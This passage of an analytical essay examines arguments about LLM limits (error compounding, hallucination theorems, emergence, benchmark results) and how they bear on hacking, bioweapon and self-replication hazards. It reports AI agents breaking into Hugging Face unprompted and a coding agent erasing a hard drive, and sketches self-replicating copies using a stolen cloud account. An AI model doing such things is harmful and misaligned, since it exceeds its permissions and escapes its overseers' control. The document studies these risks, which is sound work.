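Cutting the rate of uncorrected errors tenfold lets a system complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. The chance of success still falls exponentially with task length, so LeCun is right that any system with a constant rate of uncorrected errors will fail at tasks beyond some length. That length depends on how often the system makes errors and how many it corrects, which the formula doesn't supply.

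The same formula can be an argument for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ when each step succeeds with probability $p$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, nearly 700. On a test of single steps, the rise from 99% to 99.9% would look like progress in the field was stalling.

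### The independence assumption

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. LeCun called this "a very strong assumption" when he explained the argument to Fridman. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists independence alongside two other assumptions, that the error rate is constant and that errors are unrecoverable.

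The formula's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that makes no errors on 90% of its tasks and errs on every tenth step of the rest has the same 1% average error rate as before. But it would complete about 90% of its 1,000-step tasks, while the formula predicts 0.004%. It would do this without correcting any errors, because they are all concentrated in the tasks it fails.

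Some versions of the argument rule out recovery from errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures how far an output has strayed from a correct one, and assumes that later tokens never bring it closer. That assumption is sensible for a finished text in which every word counts, but it describes programming poorly, because an agent can run the code, see that it crashes and change the faulty line. It is also unclear what counts as an error. A commenter under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objected that a text can drift away from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

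Dependence between errors can also make accuracy fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers, then gave them words turn by turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without thinking first. Its accuracy on each turn also dropped as the task went on.

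To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories to include wrong answers at chosen rates. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made next. Larger models were no better in this respect. But models trained to write a chain of thought were not affected by their earlier mistakes, and they could also complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought couldn't complete four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. These results come from 2025 models on a toy task, but they show a real and harmful dependence on past errors that a change in training removed.

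Agents doing realistic work look less robust. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed when they had gone wrong, and many never got back on course after their first slip. The paper itself models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. If a contaminated run has a chance $r$ of recovering and $b$ of failing at each step, the error ends in failure with probability $b/(b+r)$. With $b$ at 0.05, raising $r$ from 0.05 to 0.45 cuts that probability from a half to a tenth. The 99% repair rate in the table above is therefore ambitious for an agent that checks its own work. It is more plausible when the check comes from outside the language model, such as from a compiler or a test.

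It's hard to tell from existing data which pattern agents follow. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, much as in LeCun's formula. In 2026 he concluded instead that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that nobody can learn this from a collection of different tasks. If an agent finds some tasks easy and others hopeless, the hopeless ones account for most of the early failures, and the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Separating the two explanations requires repeated runs of the same task.

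By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a failure rate that accelerates as tasks get longer. Its projections deserve caution because the paper gives a reliability of 0.61 per step but projects 42% success over eight steps, and 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which took more than a million moves. The system split the task into single moves, asked an LLM for each move several times and chose the answer by vote. Voting reduces errors when the mistakes are unrelated. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, at least two out of three will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. The result refutes the idea that a long chain of LLM outputs must go wrong, at least if the software that splits the task and counts the votes is considered part of the LLM. But few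 real projects can be split, as this puzzle can, into a million tiny decisions of the same kind.

### What the hallucination theorems prove

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods, such as an invented court case. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can eliminate them. It defines a hallucination as any difference between the output of a computable LLM and that of a computable function that gives the true answers. It then shows that no LLM can learn every computable function, so an LLM used as a general problem solver must get some answers wrong.

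To see why, suppose all possible LLMs are in a numbered list. Define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on question 1, from the second model's answer on question 2, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. The same argument works for any list of computer programs, so it applies equally to transformers and to the systems that LeCun wants to build instead.

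*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that every model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture, algorithm or training data. Those inputs can still be a tiny share of the total. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only seven among the first million whole numbers, and the share keeps shrinking as the range grows. As the title says, the errors can be made so rare in practice that they hardly matter.

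Adam Kalai and colleagues make a more practical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), showing that the objectives of pretraining lead to errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for predicting one that appears once or never in its training data. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), ties the error rate for such facts to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, a pretrained model whose probabilities match the real frequencies should get roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

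Unlike the computability theorems, this result concerns how often errors occur, but it applies only to a model that answers. A model that says "I don't know" avoids the error, and Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on tests where a guess might earn credit but admitting ignorance never does. A model that looks up the birthday isn't relying on its memory. Their analysis describes a difficulty of learning from data and doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction.

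### World models, planning and memory

LeCun's other arguments are structural, and no theorem backs them. In the Fridman interview, he said that intelligent beings understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that LLMs can do none of these things, or only in a primitive way.

He gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview reported by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. He said LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. When asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many advise walking because it's close, overlooking that the car has to get there too. He said they also cannot plan by search, which means imagining several courses of action, working out where each would lead and choosing the best. In his view, a chain of thought only compares passages by how much they sound like a good plan. He dismisses tools and document retrieval as external additions that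 don't change how the model learns.

Part of his case is about data. In the Harvard lecture he estimated that an LLM trains on about $2\times10^{13}$ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. The objection seems fair, since most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, and a byte count doesn't measure how much there is to learn from the data.

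Researchers can test whether LLMs represent the world internally by examining their activations. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Separate classifiers trained on the network's internal activations could recover which squares held which discs. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. This showed that the network used the representation to predict moves, which the classifiers alone could not have shown.

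Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a modest form of planning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The concept "rabbit" was active inside the model before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". This shows that LeCun was wrong about what the network can do when he told Fridman that LLMs produce one word after another without planning the answer.

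These studies refute the strongest version of LeCun's claims but not a weaker one. In Othello, a list of moves completely determines the position on a 64-square board, whereas a description of a kitchen leaves out most of the kitchen. Choosing a rhyme one line ahead is also much simpler than comparing the results of different actions. A model's internal map can also be inaccurate. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist, and they performed worse when the researchers forced detours.

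The claim about memory is closest to the truth, and it matches Toner's complaint that a model doesn't get better at a job over six months. An LLM can read whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and it can save notes in files to read later. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, written text is all the memory a computation needs, but notes preserve facts better than they preserve skill.

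LeCun's specific claims have a mixed record. His 2024 slides list things that LLMs are no good for, including mathematics and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators. The claim about tools now looks wrong, because coding agents such as Claude Code do much of their work with them. His latest forecast, that everyone will see the need for a new paradigm by early 2027, is hard to test because he doesn't say what people would have to observe.

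He has also narrowed his claim. In July 2026 he granted that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In the interview that 鉅亨網 reported, he proposed that world models deal with the physical world while LLMs handle language and fields where language is the medium of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and paperwork. This matters for hazards because hacking is mostly code, as is a good deal of AI research.

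He has also called LLMs inherently unsafe because nobody can guarantee what an LLM agent will do, and cited a coding agent that wrongly erased a hard drive. His view on this is now close to Marcus's.

### Applying the limits to four hazards

The theorems are the wrong standard for judging whether an AI can hack. No computer can decide for every possible program whether it contains a flaw, but an attacker needs only one flaw in one system. The input is finite, the agent can write as long a chain of thought as its budget allows, and it can see whether each command worked. Its lack of foresight is less of a handicap because it can try things quickly and with little effort.

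Hacking doesn't need high reliability either. Under the harshest version of LeCun's formula, with a 1% error rate per step and no repairs, a 500-step attack succeeds 0.66% of the time, but 500 separate attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. Like the formula, this calculation assumes that failures are independent. If the agent fails every time for the same reason, such as not understanding the target's software, more attempts won't help. In any case, agents have already broken into Hugging Face, so no theorem can rule out their hacking a real company.

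Biological weapons are a better case for the sceptic, because attempts are slow and expensive and errors are hard to trace. Kalai and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to expect models to make errors about details that appear only once or twice in the training data. It doesn't show that the details that matter are this rare, and a model that can search the scientific literature need not recall them. Given the theorems, bad advice is unsurprising, but they don't limit how good the advice can get.

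LeCun's claims about planning apply most directly to automated AI research. Much of this research consists of writing code and running experiments, where a program can catch many of the errors. But choosing which experiment deserves a month of computing time requires predicting consequences that are expensive to observe. If LLMs cannot do this, they might speed up research enormously but still depend on people for direction. LeCun has offered reasons to doubt that LLMs can make such predictions, but they fall far short of a proof.

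Self-replication over a month, the example in the fair test above, demands more memory and a longer unbroken run than anything else on the list, so it should be the most vulnerable to compounding errors, but copying also protects against them. Suppose that each copy has a 60% chance of producing two working copies before it breaks down, and otherwise produces none. Most copies could be short-lived, but each would produce 1.2 successors on average, and a single original would have a one-in-three chance of starting a line that never dies out. That figure again assumes that copies fail independently. If they all rent machines from one cloud provider through the same stolen account, they will all stop when that account is closed.

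## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The theorems about transformers don't establish how big a model must be to do a particular job. Researchers have tried to find out by testing models of many sizes, and in 2022 some of the results looked alarming.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. On short sums, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

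Nobody had trained these models specifically for the tasks, and the small models' scores did not predict how the large ones would perform. If dangerous capabilities appeared the same way, a developer who tested a model for hacking ability and found none would learn little about the next, larger model. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility, naming inadvertent deception and harmful content among the risks that might exist only in future models. Anthropic has also warned that relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

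In one case described by Wei and colleagues, scale fixed a failure that researchers had suspected was due to architecture. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, given one example, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected this was because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that works in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which is also left-to-right, beat chance when it was scaled from 62 to 540 billion parameters. This is only one case, though. In 2022 every model still failed dozens of the more than 200 tasks in a collection called BIG-Bench, and Wei and colleagues accepted that some abilities might never emerge.

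### How marking can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. For example, a test might give credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
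| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers shoots up. This is LeCun's formula for multiplying errors again, except that he held the accuracy fixed and made the answer longer. In the general version, a model with $N$ parameters gets each token right with probability

$$p(N)=\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),\qquad \alpha<0,$$

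where $c$ is a constant, so $p$ rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. An answer of $L$ tokens is entirely right with probability of about $p^L$, and has about $L(1-p)$ wrong tokens. Like LeCun, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that errors are independent. They acknowledge that this is false and use it as an approximation.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. A model gets credit only when the right option has the highest probability, so that probability can rise for a long time without affecting the score. Small tests can also hide gradual improvement. A model that gets half its tokens right will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand tries, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 such questions. Gaps between the model sizes that researchers can test can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Of the four GPT-3 models available to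 Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Scores jumped as the models grew when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were marked by the number of changes needed to correct them. With the strict marking and many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The paper also created jumps on purpose, by choosing a strict enough measure, in image-processing networks that nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities.

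"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those measures. If most do, most of the claimed abilities would appear under them anyway.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI reported that the finding might "put that particular concern about AI to bed". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. The paper itself warns readers not to take it as a claim that LLMs cannot have emergent abilities.

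Even if the underlying improvement is gradual, the resulting ability is no less real. Suppose the ten tokens are instead the ten steps of a computer break-in, all of them necessary. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time will break in about once in nine tries, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about nine tries out of ten. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about practical and policy questions, where the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing.

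The finding is more useful for early warning. Anyone tracking single steps would have noticed the system improving well before it could break in reliably. But they would have to know the steps and be able to score each one, which is easy for addition and much harder for an attack that nobody has planned yet.

### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection that the jumps come from how answers are scored. They thought it incomplete because it doesn't explain why accuracy on the intermediate steps rises above chance. In later experiments, some jumps remained under less strict scoring.

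Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data. They compared the models by pretraining loss, the average of $-\log p$ that pretraining minimises, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, whatever their size. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 corresponds roughly to a probability of 11%.

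For the two exams, the team also tracked the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can rise gradually, but it began to improve at about the same point. The Brier score, another gradual measure, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But this score can fall without the model learning any answers. A model that knows none of the answers scores 1.5 on average if it picks one of four options at random with complete confidence, but 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score when they found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared, so some of the smooth improvement they saw may have come from the model becoming less overconfident.

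Snell and colleagues also found that performance on MMLU and on a test of common sense still began to rise sharply at a particular point when they measured the probability of the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists four more tasks on which performance jumped even with partial credit, including translation from French to English. Sudden changes may not require large models, since *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports some in small ones, using continuous measures taken inside the network.

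So the way tests are marked accounts for many of the jumps, but probably not all. Neither kind of jump is much evidence for or against an architectural limit, since a capability could be equally dangerous whether it arrived slowly or suddenly, though people would get less notice of a sudden one. The results on loss also show that size alone is a poor guide to danger, because a small model trained on more or better data can match a larger one.

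### The claim that emergence is in-context learning

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, the study behind the University of Bath announcement, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection. Many of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected included examples of the task in the prompt. Models can pick up a task from such examples without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Lu and colleagues suspected that large models had mainly become better at this, which would look like dozens of new skills arriving at about the same model size.

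The team tested 20 models from four families (GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA), with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had called 14 of the 22 tasks emergent in GPT-3. Seven others came from BIG-Bench, and the last was a set of school mathematics problems. The team ran each model both with five examples in the prompt and with none. Some of the models had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained on instructions paired with good responses. The team thought this might let a model use in-context learning indirectly, so the cleanest test used a model without instruction tuning and a prompt without examples.

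Under those conditions, the largest GPT-3 model beat chance on four tasks, which the smaller models' scores did not predict. Two of the margins were under five points, and the team discounted them. The other two tasks tested the grammar of nonsense words and factual knowledge about Hinduism, neither of which requires reasoning. The team concluded that no reasoning ability had emerged. To check that the test was fair, they reworded prompts for the untuned models and read samples of the output by hand. When they restored the examples and the instruction tuning, they reproduced the earlier reports of emergence.

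However, "not emergent" here can describe an ability the model has, if smaller models' scores predicted it. The same model, with no examples, beat chance on 13 of the 22 tasks, and nine of these didn't count as emergent for that reason. Five of the nine called for something like reasoning or social understanding, such as working out why people act as they do in everyday situations. On those five, the team judged that memory could answer at most four of the 50 questions they sampled. The model failed at the school mathematics and at keeping track of shuffled objects, but it had some ability on several reasoning or social tasks, and that ability had grown gradually.

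Lu and colleagues proposed "implicit in-context learning" to explain the behavior of instruction-tuned models. Their web page gives the example of a multiplication problem, where the model behaves as if it had first turned the question into a list of similar problems with answers and then continued the list. They don't claim that the model literally does this, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

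Lu and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters, with GPT-J, an untuned model with 6.7 billion. Flan-T5-large received no examples, and GPT-J received five. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models clearly beat chance or neither did. Lu and colleagues argued that there would be no substantial overlap if instruction tuning gave models a fundamentally different ability. But some tasks are easier than others, and models with different abilities would still tend to succeed on the same easy ones. The overlap is therefore likely on either theory and doesn't do much to decide between them.

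They also compared Flan-T5-large with instruction-tuned GPT-3 models more than 200 times its size, and found the same pattern on 16 of 22 tasks. They concluded that further scaling would probably not change it. However, they counted only whether a model beat chance, which can hide a lot of progress, because a model that barely beat it counted the same as one that got nearly everything right.

### From the experiment to "no threat"

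Some people fear that larger models will unpredictably acquire abilities, such as planning, that nobody trained into them. The argument against this fear is that in-context learning and instruction following already exist in weaker form in small models, so their growth is predictable. If these abilities, together with memory and skill with language, explain what LLMs do, then the evidence gives no reason to expect hidden hazardous abilities. The weakness in this argument is that people can foresee a dangerous ability and still be harmed by it.

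Lu and colleagues do not claim that future AI systems could never pose an existential threat, and they say that safety research still needs "ongoing vigilance". They set misuse aside as a separate danger. They tested only in English, could not match model sizes across families, and assumed that no test questions had leaked into the training data beyond the known cases.

Bath's press release left out most of this. It said that developers could keep deploying LLMs "without safety concerns", though people could still misuse them, and that LLMs had "no potential to master new skills without explicit instruction". The Technical University of Darmstadt's announcement of the same study was milder and closer to what the experiments found. Its headline said that independent, complex thinking was "not (yet) possible after all", and its text reported no evidence that LLMs were beginning to develop general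 intelligence.

Some of the press office's confidence came from the paper itself. It includes the phrase "affirming their safety" and extends its findings to any model that hallucinates or needs careful prompting, "regardless of scale", with GPT-4 as an example. The team hadn't tested GPT-4, because OpenAI had not released the version without instruction tuning. They argued that a model with real reasoning abilities would not hallucinate or depend on the wording of a prompt. This is a poor test, because people can reason, yet they also misremember things and answer differently when someone rewords a question.

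In the Bath release, Tayyar Madabushi dismissed the worry that an LLM might unexpectedly do something new and dangerous on its own. That is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without anyone asking them to.

Even if the explanation is right, it describes how a model does things and sets no limit on what it can do. A chess program can be explained as search plus a rule for scoring positions, and it can still beat the best human players. Lu and colleagues note that in-context learning improves markedly with scale, and they found that larger models recall more. An ability built from in-context learning and recall should therefore improve with scale too.

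The study also predates today's systems. Its most advanced model was a close relative of the original ChatGPT, and none of the 20 models had been trained with RL to produce long chains of thought or use tools. That training can make a large difference, as it did for DeepSeek's models in the running-total experiment.

Lu and colleagues do not count an ability as emergent if someone trained the model on that task. By this definition, if a developer uses RL to make a model good at finding software flaws, that potentially hazardous skill is not emergent. A model with no emergent abilities could therefore still have hazardous skills. We don't yet know whether such skills spread to tasks that nobody trained for, and tests on older models can't settle this.

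### Predicting an ability before it appears

Sudden jumps in ability would matter less if developers could predict them. Average performance over many tasks is fairly easy to predict. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives a formula that links this average to pretraining loss, but leaves predictions for individual tasks to future work.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or suddenly began to improve. Small details of the set-up also mattered. One common-sense test gave a clear trend in one research group's data and an irregular one in another's, and the groups had used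 different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues say better methods could make predictions of task performance reliable, as they did for training neural networks.

A year later, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reported better results for predicting loss. The team trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and successfully predicted the loss of a model about eight times larger. This required trying hundreds of combinations of training settings at each size, which researchers rarely do. Predictions for models much larger than that were unreliable because small errors in the estimates grew.

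Developers also cannot work out a model's capabilities from its loss alone. When the training data are held fixed, models with the same loss have the same capabilities, but someone has to train a model to that loss to find out what they are. Lourie and colleagues accept that researchers often cannot predict them in advance. The relationship between loss and capability no longer holds if the data change, and developers often change their data.

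Another approach predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others. Kearns improved on an earlier version by separating a model's size from its abilities, and predicted scores on tests that he had left out when fitting his statistical model. But other AI models had already taken those tests, so this falls short of predicting an ability that no model has shown.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, comes closer to that. Snell and colleagues found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more examples shift the starting point further. They described performance as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, and rising in a straight line after that. They then fitted a curve for how the threshold moves with the number of training examples $D$:

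$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

They extended this curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to estimate when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning. They checked the method on four tests that larger models had already begun to pass, basing their predictions only on smaller models that had not yet begun to pass them. In some cases, its predictions held for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

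Kearns, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since the transformer's introduction. At that rate, a forecast that reaches four times the current compute looks only about nine months ahead. A developer worried about hacking could still use the method, given a few hundred training examples and a reliable way to score the results. But the same finding means that someone who can fine-tune a weaker model might obtain the ability before ordinary prompting reveals it. The method also relies on pretraining loss to measure progress. RL can improve a model's reasoning and tool use without lowering that loss, so the forecast could miss abilities that a developer adds after pretraining.

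## Reasoning tests on unfamiliar problems

Sceptics doubt that an LLM's skills carry over to tasks nobody trained it for. They think it only recombines solutions from its training data. If so, it should do well on a familiar problem and badly on a version that differs in a way the data didn't cover. A system that had learned the underlying rule would do about equally well on both. If the problems are new, a model can't pass such a test just by having memorized a lot.

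### Altered school problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, tested models on altered versions of GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. It turned 100 of the problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Almost every model did worse when the numbers changed, though the strongest lost very little. Scores fell further when the problems had added clauses that required extra steps.

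Performance fell most, by up to 65%, when the problems included a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the altered version mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. The team suggested that LLMs copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

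The results support a weaker claim. A model that had only memorised answers would score close to zero once the numbers changed, and the better models scored far higher. The kiwi mistake shows a habit learned from schoolbooks, where nearly every number is needed, and schoolchildren pick up the same habit. The mistake's effect on scores also varied a lot between models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained with RL to reason at length, lost less than a fifth of its score.

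### Puzzles that grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers varied the size of puzzles instead of their wording. They used the Tower of Hanoi, jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and a river crossing in which certain passengers can't be left together. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The team compared models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1, with closely related models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3, and checked every move with a program.

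On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near this collapse, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped. The team concluded that a chain of thought delays the collapse but does not remove its cause.

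*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three objections. Writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi takes more text than the models could produce, and some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. The river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of passengers with a three-seat boat, but the checker counted those cases as failures. When allowed to write a short program to print the moves, the models solved the tower with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves.

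Sceptics answered each of these points. Marcus pointed out in June 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at eight disks, where the solution takes 255 moves and fits easily within the model's output limit. The same model failed the river crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible cases don't explain the breakdown. Many programming textbooks include a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, so a model can write one from memory.

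However, LeCun's formula for multiplying errors predicts much of the collapse on the tower. By that formula, a model that gets 99% of its moves right will finish five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8%, and ten disks practically never. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and a person writing them out by hand would slip too. The river crossing is better evidence for the sceptics, because slips can't account for failure within 11 moves. That puzzle has no simple rule for the next move, so the solver has to look ahead.

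Even so, the models tested were from early 2025. The voting system that made a million moves without an error was solving the same tower puzzle, with 20 disks. The objection about tools also matters more for hazards, which depend on the whole system, than for a theory of reasoning.

### The coloured grids

School problems and classic puzzles resemble things in the training data, and nobody outside the companies can say how closely. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to get around this. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, such as filling every enclosed shape or sliding objects until they touch a wall. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and the tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only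 basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests and keeps some tasks hidden from developers. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says that two people who tried the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the organisers kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. So "humans solve 100%" means that some untrained people can solve each task, not that a typical person can solve them all.

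For years LLMs did badly at ARC-AGI-1. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% by making 1,024 attempts at each task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the run cost $456,000 for 100 tasks, at prices ARC Prize applied later. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training affected the score.

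The best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, which seemed to restore the gap between people and machines. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest released model, had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The cost had also fallen sharply. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls GPT-5.6's cost per task on both versions of the test negligible.

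In 2025, LLMs scored near 3% on grid puzzles they had not seen, but within fourteen months their scores had risen well above that. The format had been public for years, however, and developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, so a model may be meeting a new rule in a very familiar kind of problem.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, changed the format to 135 small turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no rules or stated goal, and has to learn by trial and error what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games require: exploration, modelling (working out how the game behaves), goal-setting and planning.

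The scoring is unusual and affects how to read the results. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, a model that finishes a level in $a$ actions, where a capable person needed $h$, earns

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

Later levels carry more weight, and thinking between actions doesn't affect the score. At launch, $h$ was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A score of 63% could mean that a model played 63% of the levels perfectly and failed the others, or that it finished all of them with about a quarter more actions than a very good human player.

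OpenAI estimated from records of human play that the average tester would score 48% by this formula on the public games (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because its models were doing poorly, but the formula compares everyone with the second-best player, so the average is bound to be well below 100%.

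At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. By November, the best result on the same minimal harness was 81.2%, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

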